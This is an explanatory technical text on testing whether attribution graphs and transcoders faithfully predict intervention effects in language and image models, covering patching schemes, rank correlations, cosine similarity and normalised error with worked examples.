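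The experiment is really a test of knock-on effects. Suppose that in a graph, feature A in layer 2 excites feature B in layer 6, B excites feature C in layer 10, and C promotes an output token X, with no other edges between them. Researchers inhibit A with constrained patching over a range that ends at layer 5.

B's activation falls. From layer 6 onwards, the real MLPs compute their outputs from the changed residual stream. If they use B's direction as the transcoder implies, they will write less of whatever activates C, and C will fall too. If their outputs don't depend on that direction, or if other components compensate, C may hardly change. The same reasoning applies to the step from C to X. Because B was almost certain to fall, the evidence for the graph has to come from C and from the probability of X.

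Extending the range to layer 9 would spoil the test, because the MLP outputs in layers 6 to 9 would stay fixed whatever happened to B, and C would not change. Someone who expected C to fall might conclude that the graph was wrong, when the experiment had blocked the path from B to C.

If an experiment uses the same rule to set the range of fixed layers for many feature pairs, its average score can mix pairs that show only direct effects with pairs that also show indirect ones. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in a set of graphs, they used the feature's own layer and the next two as the range, a choice they describe as arbitrary. For a feature in layer 4, the range is layers 4 to 6. Targets in layers 5, 6 and 7 receive only fixed MLP outputs, so the change in them is the direct effect alone. Targets from layer 8 onwards can also show indirect effects through MLPs that were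 free to respond.

The guarantee also means that a wrong edge can pass the test. In the hand-built XOR network described earlier, the transcoder bypassed the second layer with first-layer features that write the final answer directly. If researchers perturb one of those features over both layers, they overwrite the second layer's output, so the answer changes exactly as the edge predicts, however the real second layer would have responded. Perturbing only the first layer could reveal the mismatch.

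### Interventions in circuit-tracer

Researchers outside Anthropic can run these experiments with circuit-tracer, the library by Hanna and colleagues. The user specifies the layer, token position, feature index and new activation for an intervention. In one example, the user sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3 of the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The library returns the model's new logits and the new activations of the transcoder features. The user can intervene without first computing a graph, but then has no prediction to compare with the result.

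The library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching and direct-effects patching as options. The default is convenient for exploring what a feature does, but Ameisen and colleagues recommend constrained patching for testing a graph, so a user has to change the setting to do that. Direct-effects patching isolates the effects that are nearly guaranteed to match.

The user also chooses which features to perturb together, how strongly, and, in constrained patching, over which layers. These choices can greatly change the result. In the three-layer example, ablating A leaves C at 2 with iterative patching over layers 1 and 2, and at 4 with constrained patching over the same layers. A reported effect is hard to interpret without this information.

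In one of the library's demonstrations, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set features for California, found with a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, a range late enough for all the chosen features to have an effect.

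The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This is good evidence that the model uses information about the state to choose the capital. It is weaker evidence for any single edge, because the experiment strongly changed two groups of features at once and measured only the output. In a 2025 report by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that Gemma's graph for this task also has shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin. Ablating only the Texas features and measuring the features downstream would better test how much the answer depends on the route through Texas.

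The library can also keep a feature perturbed while the model generates several tokens. In another demonstration, Hanna and colleagues used the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" and set features for Spanish to −2 times their original value at every position except the start-of-text marker. The model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". With the intervention, it continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics". An attribution graph explains only the next token on a fixed prompt, so it does not cover the later words in this continuation. The experiment supports the label "Spanish" for these features, but it does not test how accurately the graph's edges predict the size of an effect.

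## Rank correlation between predicted influence and observed effect

Researchers ablate each feature in a graph in turn and record two numbers for each pair of source and target features. The first is the source's influence on the target, calculated from the graph. The second is the change in the target after the source is ablated, measured in the underlying model. Pairs with more influence should show larger changes, and a rank correlation measures how closely the two orderings agree.

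### Spearman, Pearson and sign agreement

Spearman correlation compares two rankings. For $n$ pairs without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pair $i$'s rank by prediction and its rank by observed effect. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Here are five invented pairs:

| Predicted influence | Rank | Observed effect | Rank | Squared difference |
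|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.08 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.10 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. If we compare the five pairs two at a time, the one with the larger prediction also has the larger effect in eight of the ten comparisons.

Dividing every observed effect by 100 leaves the ranks unchanged, so the score is still 0.8. Rank correlation therefore suits influence, which has no units, but a graph can score well even if every effect in the real model is a hundredth of the size a reader of the graph would expect.

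Pearson correlation uses the values themselves. If $x_i$ is the prediction for pair $i$ and $y_i$ the observed effect, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The five pairs above give 0.81. Dividing the effects by 100 doesn't change the score either, because that only makes the line less steep.

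Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ greatly when a few values are much larger than the rest. Suppose the predictions are 0.9, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and the observed effects are 0.80, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The largest prediction goes with the largest effect, but the other four are in reverse order. Spearman is 0, while Pearson is 0.998 because a line from the small values to the large one passes close to every point. This graph would be useful for finding the strongest connection but misleading for comparing the weaker ones.

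A common compromise is to take logarithms of both lists before computing the Pearson correlation. This stops the largest values from dominating, and the correlation is 1 whenever the effect is proportional to some positive power of the prediction.

Sign agreement is the fraction of pairs in which the predicted and observed changes go in the same direction. It needs a signed predictor, so it works for edge weights but not for influence. It also counts any effect in the right direction as full agreement, however small the effect is. If nine out of ten edges in a test are positive, a predictor that labels every edge positive scores 90%.

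### Influence of one feature on another

Ameisen and colleagues used Spearman correlation to test how well graph influence predicts the effect of one feature on another. One concern was that components inactive on the original prompt, which the graph leaves out, might become active after an ablation and dampen its effect.

They took the graphs for 20 prompts, ablated every feature in each graph, and recorded the activations of the features downstream. They used constrained patching from the ablated feature's own layer $i$ to layer $i+2$. If a target's activation was $a_t$ before the ablation and $a_t'$ after it, the observed effect was

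$$\frac{|a_t' - a_t|}{a_t}.$$

The Spearman correlation between influence and this effect was 0.72, averaged over the 20 prompts.

If influence and effect were related in the way that two normally distributed variables are, a rank correlation of 0.72 would mean that, of two randomly chosen feature pairs, the one with more influence has the larger effect about 76% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. So influence is a useful guide to which effects are large, but a reader who uses it to compare two particular connections will often be wrong.

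Ameisen and colleagues also plotted influence against effect for three prompts. Few pairs had high influence but no effect. Such pairs would make someone reading the graph believe in a connection that the model doesn't use. There were also few pairs with low influence but a large effect, which researchers might remove when pruning the graph without noticing the loss.

The main gap in this test is that Ameisen and colleagues did not report how well a simpler baseline, such as the direct edge between two features, would rank the same pairs. Without that comparison, the 0.72 correlation doesn't establish how much the indirect paths contribute.

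A direct-edge baseline might do quite well, because direct effects between nearby features are nearly certain to match the graph. Suppose the source is in layer 4 and the target is in layer 5. No feature lies between them, so the influence is the direct edge divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the target's incoming edges:

$$\frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}.$$

If the target stays active, the observed effect is about $|A_{s \to t}|/a_t$. Predicted influence and observed effect then rank the sources of any one target in the same order, however the model's MLPs work, so the rankings can differ only when the comparison involves different targets. For example, a target with inputs of 2, 3 and −1 has an activation of 4. The source that contributes 2 has an influence of 2/6, or 0.33, but removing it has an effect of 2/4, or 0.5. If the inputs were 2 and 4, both numbers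 would be 0.33.

For targets in layers 6 and 7, the method can make a correct graph look worse than it is, because constrained patching blocks indirect paths that count towards influence. Only targets from layer 8 onwards provide evidence about how the model's MLPs respond, yet the 0.72 correlation combines all of these pairs. A separate correlation for each distance between source and target would be more informative.

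### Influence on the model's output

Ameisen and colleagues did compare influence with simpler predictors when they tested its relation to the model's output. On a sample of 20 prompts, they again ablated every feature with constrained patching, this time trying several ranges of layers. They measured how much each ablation changed the model's next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are two probability distributions over the next token, this is

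$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Like influence, it has no sign, so an ablation counts as a change whether it makes the right answer more or less likely.

They then computed the Pearson correlation between the log of the divergence and the log of each of three predictors: the feature's influence on the output, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its activation. Influence predicted the effects best, followed by edge weight and then activation.

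Logarithms are a sensible choice here because, for small changes, KL divergence grows faster than the size of the change. If a model assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to two tokens and an ablation moves them to 60% and 40%, the divergence from the original distribution is about 0.022 (using natural logarithms). Moving them to 50% and 50% doubles the shift but makes the divergence almost four times as large, at about 0.082. On logarithmic scales, a relationship of this kind is close to a straight line.

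Activation is a reasonable baseline because ablating a strongly active feature removes more from the model than ablating a weakly active one. The comparison with direct edges is more important because it shows whether the indirect paths help. If those paths had little to do with how the model works, adding them should have made the predictions worse. Adding them improved the predictions, which is better evidence for the indirect paths than the 0.72 correlation, although it applies only to effects on the output, not on other features.

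A later experiment tested whether knowing a feature's connections helps to predict its effect on the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features of a cross-layer transcoder that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar tokens. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The first feature was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

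The researchers collected ten groups of three to five such lookalike features. In each group, only one feature changed the output on a given prompt when suppressed. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to have this effect, and scored the position of the correct one from 0 (first) to 1 (last). A random ranking would average 0.5. With only the texts that activated each feature most strongly, the score was 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes gave 0.446, and adding its main downstream connections instead gave 0.381. With all three kinds of information, the score was 0.355.

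Connections were therefore the most useful addition, but the right feature was still hard to find with them. The experiment is only loosely comparable with the KL test because it used connection strengths weighted by how often features are active together across many texts, rather than a graph for the specific prompt, and because a language model rather than a formula interpreted the connections. The sample was also small, at ten groups.

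### Pairwise ablations in an image generator

*DifFRACT* repeated the test between features on FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns noise into an image in four steps, with several changes that make the test more demanding. In the layers that the graphs cover, the model processes image positions and prompt tokens in two separate streams that interact through attention. Because the model does not predict a next token, each graph explains the preactivation of one chosen feature.

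The test used 86 graphs, 51 for features in the image stream and 35 for features in the text stream. In each graph, the researchers took the 30 features with the most total influence on other features. They ablated each one at a single position and measured the absolute change in the preactivation of each of the other 29. This gave 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs per graph.

The researchers ablated features in the original image model and let everything after the ablation run freely, so attention patterns, normalisation and later MLP outputs could all change. Because they used per-layer transcoders, they also did not have to choose a range of layers. This avoids most of the agreement that is guaranteed when attention is frozen and MLP outputs are fixed.

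The researchers also discarded pairs in which the predicted and actual effects were both practically zero. Effects only run forward through the network, so at least half of the 870 ordered pairs could not show an effect in either the graph or the model. Keeping them would have inflated the score. For example, adding five pairs with zeros for both numbers to the five invented pairs from earlier raises their Spearman correlation from 0.8 to 0.97.

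These are the results:

| | Image stream (51 graphs) | Text stream (35 graphs) |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman, mean | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Spearman, median | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Spearman, lowest to highest | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.32 to 0.73 |
| Pearson, mean | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Pearson, median | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Pearson, lowest to highest | 0.61 to 0.91 | 0.37 to 0.93 |

Pearson is higher than Spearman in both streams. *DifFRACT* attributes this to a few pairs with high influence and large effects, which dominate Pearson as the single large value did in the earlier example. The order is much less reliable among pairs with low or middling influence. Two pairs with similar predicted influence can have actual effects that differ by a factor of ten or more. This scatter is wider in the text stream, which explains why Spearman is lower there while Pearson is nearly the same.

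Some of the scatter probably comes from the choice of units. Influence is a share of the target's input, while the measured effect is an absolute change in preactivation. If one target's inputs add up to 50 in absolute terms and another's add up to 5, a source that supplies a tenth of each should change them by 5 and 0.5. The effects differ by a factor of ten for the same influence, even though the graph is accurate for both targets. Ameisen and colleagues divided each change by the target's original activation, which removes much of this difference. Using the same measure in the image model would show how much of the scatter comes from errors in the graph.

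The text-stream results also show that a more complete graph isn't necessarily better at predicting the effects of interventions. After pruning, features accounted for an average of 84% of the chosen feature's preactivation in the text-stream graphs, excluding constant terms, but only 46% in the image-stream graphs. Error nodes accounted for 3.5% and 30%, respectively. Yet the text-stream graphs ranked the effects of ablations less accurately. The comparison is rough because the completeness figures concern one chosen feature per graph, whereas the ablations involve 30 others.

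*DifFRACT* compares its image-stream mean of 0.68 with the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues reported, and concludes that its transcoders capture the model's mechanisms about equally well. The two tests differ too much to support this conclusion. One test covered every feature in each graph, and the other covered only the 30 most influential. Leaving out weak features narrows the range of predictions, which tends to lower a correlation. Letting attention change probably lowers it further, since the graphs don't account for those changes. On the other hand, the 86 graphs came from the paper's own case studies and are not an independent sample of the image model's behavior.

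I would put more weight on the spread between graphs than on the averages.

The image-stream scores range from 0.35 to 0.90, so the average of 0.68 is a poor guide to the score of any one graph. A researcher who plans to rely on a particular graph should run the ablations for it.

### Signed edges in long conversations

Neither of these feature-to-feature tests can show whether a graph's edges have the right signs. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) tested signed edge weights directly in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They focused on long conversations, for which ordinary attribution graphs become unmanageable because every token has its own features. They estimate that a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens would produce about 128,000 feature nodes across four layers.

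Der and colleagues instead described each turn of the conversation with a single set of features. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their own input activations. A turn-averaged SAE reconstructs the mean activation over a turn's tokens, which would reduce the 128,000 nodes to about 5,000. They compared it with an ordinary per-token SAE and with a nested SAE, in which half the features also learn to reconstruct the turn's mean.

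Der and colleagues used three types of SAE at four layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. With each type, they built a graph for each of 300 conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns. For the 40 highest-weighted edges between layers in each graph, they added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of the source turn, then measured the change in the target feature's preactivation. This came to 36,000 interventions.

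Sign agreement averaged close to 100% for all three feature types and never fell below 95% on any graph. Per-token features had the highest Spearman correlation and nested features the highest Pearson correlation. Turn-averaged features had weaker correlations, which Der and colleagues expected because averaging discards detail. The correlations fell for all three types as conversations got longer.

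Testing only the strongest edges makes the sign result less impressive. A strong edge is less likely than a weak one to have the wrong sign, because a small error can't reverse its sign. If "highest-weighted" means the largest positive weights, then the graphs predicted only increases, and the test could not show whether they identify inhibition correctly. The test also can't detect connections that the graph wrongly treats as weak.

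The same choice makes the correlations a harder test. Spearman falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when we keep only the top three of the five invented pairs, because this removes the easy comparisons between strong and weak pairs. A graph can therefore have a low correlation among its 40 strongest edges even if it separates strong edges from weak ones very well.

There is a further problem with the correlations, which is that the edge weight and the intervention measure different things. The weight of an edge from feature $A$ to feature $B$ is

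$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|} \sum_{t \in T_A} a_{A,t}\,(d_A \cdot g_t),$$

where $T_A$ is the source turn, $|T_A|$ is its number of tokens, $a_{A,t}$ is the activation of $A$ at token $t$, $d_A$ is the feature's direction with length 1, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $B$'s average preactivation at that token. The weight includes the source's activation. The intervention adds the same amount of every feature, whatever its activation was.

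For a turn-averaged feature, the activation $a_A$ is the same throughout the turn. If the gradient described the model perfectly, the intervention would change $B$ by

$$\sum_{t \in T_A} d_A \cdot g_t = \frac{|T_A|}{a_A}\, W_{A \to B}.$$

The factor $|T_A|/a_A$ varies from edge to edge, so even perfect edge weights would not correlate perfectly with the observed changes. Suppose two source features are active in the same ten-token turn. Feature F has an activation of 10, and adding one unit of it at every token raises the target by 1. Feature G has an activation of 1, and adding one unit of it at every token raises the target by 5. Their edge weights are 1 and 0.5, so F ranks first by edge weight, but G ranks first by observed change. Ablating F would lower the target by 10 and ablating G would lower it by 5, which matches the ranking by edge weight.

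The mismatch also involves position for per-token and nested features, whose activations vary from token to token. The intervention adds the vector even at tokens where the feature was inactive. Der and colleagues chose this so the intervention would cover a whole turn, as the edge weight does, but the edge weight counts only the tokens where the feature is active. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a vision model whose wiring follows a map of real neurons, likewise found that attribution scores agreed better with measured effects when researchers computed them for the intervention they then carried out.

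For turn-averaged features, the mismatch can't affect sign agreement, because turn lengths and activations are positive. It could still contribute to the fall in correlation in longer conversations. Der and colleagues attribute that fall to higher-order effects, which a gradient doesn't capture and which accumulate over longer sequences. But a conversation with more turns also tends to have source turns of more varied lengths, and the intervention has a larger effect in a long turn because it changes more tokens. Repeating the experiment with each feature's own activation instead of the unit vector, and dividing the result by the length of the source turn, would help separate the two explanations.

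## Cosine similarity and error between predicted and observed activation changes

A rank correlation scores a graph one pair of features at a time and ignores how large the effects are. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test, in which they applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and to the underlying model and compared how the activations changed at every later layer. The test has five steps:

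1. Store the activations of both models on the prompt.
2. Apply the same perturbation to both models at one token position.
3. Run both models forward with attention patterns frozen. In the underlying model, the MLPs respond to the changed input. In the local replacement model, the transcoder features respond, and the error terms stay constant.
4. At each later layer, subtract the stored activations from the new ones. The result is the net perturbation.
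5. Compare the two models' net perturbations.

The two models match exactly without a perturbation, so any disagreement comes from how they respond to one. In the local replacement model, a perturbation can activate features that were inactive on the original prompt and are therefore missing from the attribution graph. This means the test evaluates the model that the graph describes rather than the graph itself, and predictions made from the graph's edges alone could be worse than the scores suggest.

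### Why the test compares changes

Comparing the perturbed activations directly would make almost any replacement model look good, because most of each activation was there before the perturbation.

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and its value at some layer is (20, 10) in both the underlying model and the local replacement model. After a perturbation, the underlying model's value is (24, 13), a change of (4, 3). The table shows three possible responses from the local replacement model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

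| Value in the local replacement model | Change | Cosine between activations | Cosine between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (25, 10) | (5, 0) | 0.993 | 0.8 |
| (20, 10) | none | 0.999 | undefined |
| (16, 7) | (−4, −3) | 0.996 | −1 |

Comparing the activations themselves gives the best score to the model that did not respond at all, and scores a model that moved in exactly the wrong direction higher than one that was mostly right. Cosine similarity between the changes in activation ranks the models sensibly.

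Comparing activations directly makes more sense when the two models aren't made to match beforehand. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLPs it studied in FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders, left out the error terms, and compared the final image representations with those of the original model on 512 prompts. It used cosine similarity and mean squared error, as Ameisen and colleagues did, but applied no perturbation.

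Two networks can have similar activations and still behave differently when researchers combine their parts. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used sparse modules to imitate a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and measured the error in the activations between layers. This error stayed low when one term was removed from the training objective. But replacing only some of the original model's layers with their imitations then shifted its next-token probabilities much more than it did with the term included.

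### Cosine similarity and normalised error

Let $u$ be the net perturbation in the underlying model and $v$ the net perturbation in the local replacement model, at the same layer. Their cosine similarity is

$$c = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. Doubling the length of $v$ leaves $c$ unchanged, so cosine similarity measures only direction.

Mean squared error also depends on size. Normalising it by the squared length of the true change gives

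$$E = \frac{\|v-u\|^2}{\|u\|^2}.$$

In the first row of the table above, $u = (4, 3)$ and $v = (5, 0)$. Both have length 5, their cosine is $20/25 = 0.8$, and the error is $(1 + 9)/25 = 0.4$.

The two measures are related. Expanding the numerator of $E$ gives $\|v\|^2 + \|u\|^2 - 2\,u \cdot v$. If $r = \|v\|/\|u\|$ is the ratio of the predicted size to the true size, dividing by $\|u\|^2$ gives

$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2rc.$$

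This can also be written as

$$E = (1 - c^2) + (r - c)^2.$$

The term $1 - c^2$ is the error left after the best possible rescaling of the prediction, and it depends only on direction. The term $(r-c)^2$ is the additional error from having the wrong size. It is zero when $r = c$, so a prediction that points slightly the wrong way has the lowest error when it is a little too small.

The next table gives the error for several combinations of direction and size.

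| Size ratio $r$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 0.8$ | $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1.6 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 5.20 | 7.00 |

A prediction of no change has an error of 1, so any prediction with an error above 1 is worse than predicting that the perturbation does nothing. At a cosine of 0.8, the error rises above 1 once the predicted change is more than 1.6 times the size of the observed change. At three times the observed size, with the same cosine, the error is 5.2. Most of that error comes from size, since a prediction of that size in exactly the right direction would still have an error of 4.

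If the cosine is positive and the predicted change is smaller than the true one, the normalised error is always below 2. The error has no upper limit when the predicted change is too large, so a very large error means that the local replacement model responds too strongly.

### Three kinds of perturbation

Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the two models by adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random direction to it, or perturbing a feature in an earlier layer, which they call an upstream feature.

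Adding a feature's encoder vector raises the feature's preactivation more than adding any other vector of the same length. Ameisen and colleagues describe encoder vectors as the directions the replacement model is most sensitive to. The underlying model may not be especially sensitive to them, because they come from the transcoder's weights. These perturbations can therefore reveal cases where the transcoder responds strongly and the real MLPs don't.

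Random directions are the most independent of the three because they don't depend on the transcoder. But they may fall in dimensions that the model barely uses, so the response to them may reveal little about how the model processes normal text. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, an interim research report, perturbing a real activation of GPT-2 affected the output less than expected, as if real activations sat in the middle of flat regions. A replacement model may fail to reproduce that flatness and still respond correctly to the activation changes between one real text and another.

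Ameisen and colleagues believe that upstream features give the most realistic perturbations of the three, because features are active on ordinary text and write vectors that later layers regularly receive. Perturbing these features is also closest to how researchers use attribution graphs, since researchers usually want to know what would happen if a particular feature were weaker or stronger.

The realism makes the test somewhat less independent, because the transcoder supplies the vector that researchers add or remove. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that feature interventions in general still provide a partly independent check. The features belong to the transcoder, but researchers observe the effect in the original model. If the transcoder misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that do not appear there. The same argument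 applies to the net perturbation $u$, which the original model's own MLPs help to produce.

### One layer after the perturbation

Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4 one layer after the perturbation. They describe the two models' responses as reasonably similar at this distance.

With a cosine of 0.8, the error must be at least $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$. The reported error of 0.4 is close to that minimum, which suggests that the local replacement model gets the size of the change about right at this distance and that most of the error comes from direction. With $E = 0.4$ and $c = 0.8$, the formula gives a size ratio of 1 or 0.6, so the predicted changes could be the correct size or somewhat too small. This inference is rough because the formula applies to each perturbation separately, while the published figures are averages.

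Cosine similarity varies with the layer and the kind of perturbation. For the 10-million-feature transcoder of the 18-layer model, it was around 0.6–0.8 one layer after the perturbation. At 0.6, the lowest possible normalized squared error is 0.64. A prediction of the correct size has an error of 0.8, not much better than the error of 1 from predicting no change.

A cosine of 0.8 is far above chance, since two random 1,000-dimensional vectors typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But chance is too easy a baseline for residual stream activations, because a vector injected at one layer carries over to the next, whatever the MLP does. Both models' net perturbations therefore contain that vector, which alone makes them similar.

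For example, suppose researchers add a vector of length 1, and the real MLP responds with a change of length 0.5 at right angles to it. The net perturbation then has length $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12. A transcoder whose features never activate doesn't respond to the perturbation, so its net perturbation is just the injected vector. The cosine between the two net perturbations is $1/1.12 \approx 0.89$, and the normalised error is $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. In this invented case, a transcoder that explains nothing gets better scores than those reported for the real transcoder.

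An empty transcoder's scores in the real test would depend on how strongly the MLPs respond. If their response were twice the length of the injected vector, the same calculation would give a cosine similarity of 0.45 and an error of 0.8. Scores for a model with its MLP outputs held constant would therefore make the reported 0.8 much easier to interpret. Researchers could also compare only the changes in MLP outputs, which would exclude the part that both models carry forward automatically.

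The cosine can also be high when the prediction for an individual feature is bad. In the example with changes of (4, 3) and (5, 0), the cosine is 0.8. The local replacement model predicts that a feature that reads the first dimension will rise by 5, and it actually rises by 4. The model predicts no change for a feature that reads the second dimension, but that feature rises by 3.

### Errors over several layers

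The models differ considerably more in later layers. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the direction of the net perturbation gradually becomes less accurate, while errors in its size can become "catastrophic".

The formula for $E$ helps to explain how the two measures can separate so far. Suppose the cosine starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.03 per layer, and the predicted change starts at the right size but grows 20% too much at every layer. These numbers are invented, but they give the following pattern:

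| Layers after the perturbation | Cosine | Size ratio | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 5.2 | 22 |

After ten layers, the predicted direction is still fairly informative, but the error is 22 times that of predicting no change. The 20% excess at each layer compounds, and the error measure squares the result. A model whose predicted change instead became too small by the same factor at each layer would have an error of only 0.83 after ten layers. This second model would seem far better to a reader who saw only the normalised errors, although both models get the direction equally right and miss the size by the same factor.

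Ameisen and colleagues suspect that much of the error in the size of the predicted changes comes from the frozen normalisation denominators, which can't adjust when a perturbation changes the residual stream's norm.

From these results, Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the local replacement model predicts the effects of a perturbation reasonably well a few layers downstream, but much worse many layers downstream. They suggest that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level. Ideally, they write, one could accurately predict how perturbing any feature, at any layer, would affect any other feature.

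They also acknowledge that the decay seems to conflict with their case studies, in which perturbations usually had the expected effects. The apparent conflict may arise partly because those experiments mostly checked whether an effect went in the expected direction. A predicted fall that is three times too large passes that check but has a normalised error of at least 4. The rank correlation of 0.72 may not reflect errors in size either.

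### Dictionary size

One might expect a larger transcoder to respond more like the underlying model, since most of the other evaluations by Ameisen and colleagues improved with transcoder size. They trained cross-layer transcoders with between 300,000 and 10 million features for the 18-layer model. The larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately and had more interpretable features, and the replacement models built from them matched the underlying model's next token more often.

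In the perturbation experiments, transcoders of every size predicted the direction of activation changes about equally well, with signs that the largest were slightly worse when the researchers perturbed upstream features. Larger transcoders made greater errors in predicting the magnitude of the changes. So reducing the reconstruction error does not necessarily make the local replacement model respond more accurately, and a researcher who chooses a transcoder by its reconstruction error may get one that predicts the magnitude of effects less well.

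An experiment on an open model gives some reason to doubt that additional features describe the MLP's own computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting weights within each pair. The number of features with a close match in the other transcoder was 9,800 when each transcoder had about 32,000 features, and 22,000 when each had about a million. Making the dictionary roughly 30 times larger therefore only about doubled the number of features that training found reliably, and their share of all feature activations fell from 29.6% to 13.7%.

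A feature that depends on the starting weights is less likely to correspond to something in the underlying model. This experiment used per-layer transcoders and did not perturb anything, so it supports Ameisen and colleagues' result only indirectly.

### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues ran the same test with per-layer transcoders and found cosines broadly similar to those of cross-layer transcoders. The per-layer transcoders had a lower normalised error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest ones it then grew slightly faster over several layers.

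The faster growth may occur because a per-layer feature often has to act through a chain of other features to affect a distant layer. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. If each step inflated an effect by 20%, the effect would be about 1.5 times its correct size after 2.3 steps and about twice its correct size after 3.7.

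Shorter paths are not necessarily more faithful, though, because the real model may well pass the information along a chain of layers, as the per-layer graph indicates. In that case, the cross-layer transcoder has fewer opportunities for error when it predicts the effect of perturbing the start of the chain, but its features don't represent the later steps.

The comparison required some care because the normalised error depends on the size of the perturbation. If both models were linear, doubling the perturbation would double $u$ and $v$ and leave $E$ unchanged. But a transcoder feature switches on abruptly when its preactivation crosses a threshold.

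Suppose a feature has a preactivation of 1 and a threshold of 2, so it is off. Suppose also that a perturbation changes the real MLP's output in the feature's direction by half the amount it adds to the preactivation. If the perturbation adds 0.5, the real output changes by 0.25 but the feature stays off, so the error is 1. If the perturbation adds 2, the real output changes by 1 but the feature jumps from 0 to 3, so the error is 4.

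Ameisen and colleagues adjusted each perturbation of a layer-5 feature so that it changed layer 6 by a constant proportion of its magnitude. Otherwise, one type of transcoder could have had a lower error than another only because its features produced smaller perturbations.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) also found little difference between the two types of transcoder. It replaced MLPs with transcoders in ViT-B/32, a model that processes images in patches, and measured how well the model still classified images without task-specific training. Both types stayed close to the original's performance when they replaced only late layers, but did worse when they replaced all layers at every position in the image. Small inaccuracies seem to accumulate over layers, as in the perturbation test, but here they came from imperfect reconstruction of normal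 inputs.

### Related measurements on open models

Work on open models has mostly used other measures. In *CLT-Forge*, which describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) reported that transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explained about 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. None of these measures involves perturbing the underlying model.

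Using such scores in place of the perturbation test would be risky, since one can improve while another worsens. Lindsey and colleagues trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to bring the replacement model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's. The KL divergence between them improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The fraction of unexplained variance barely changed.

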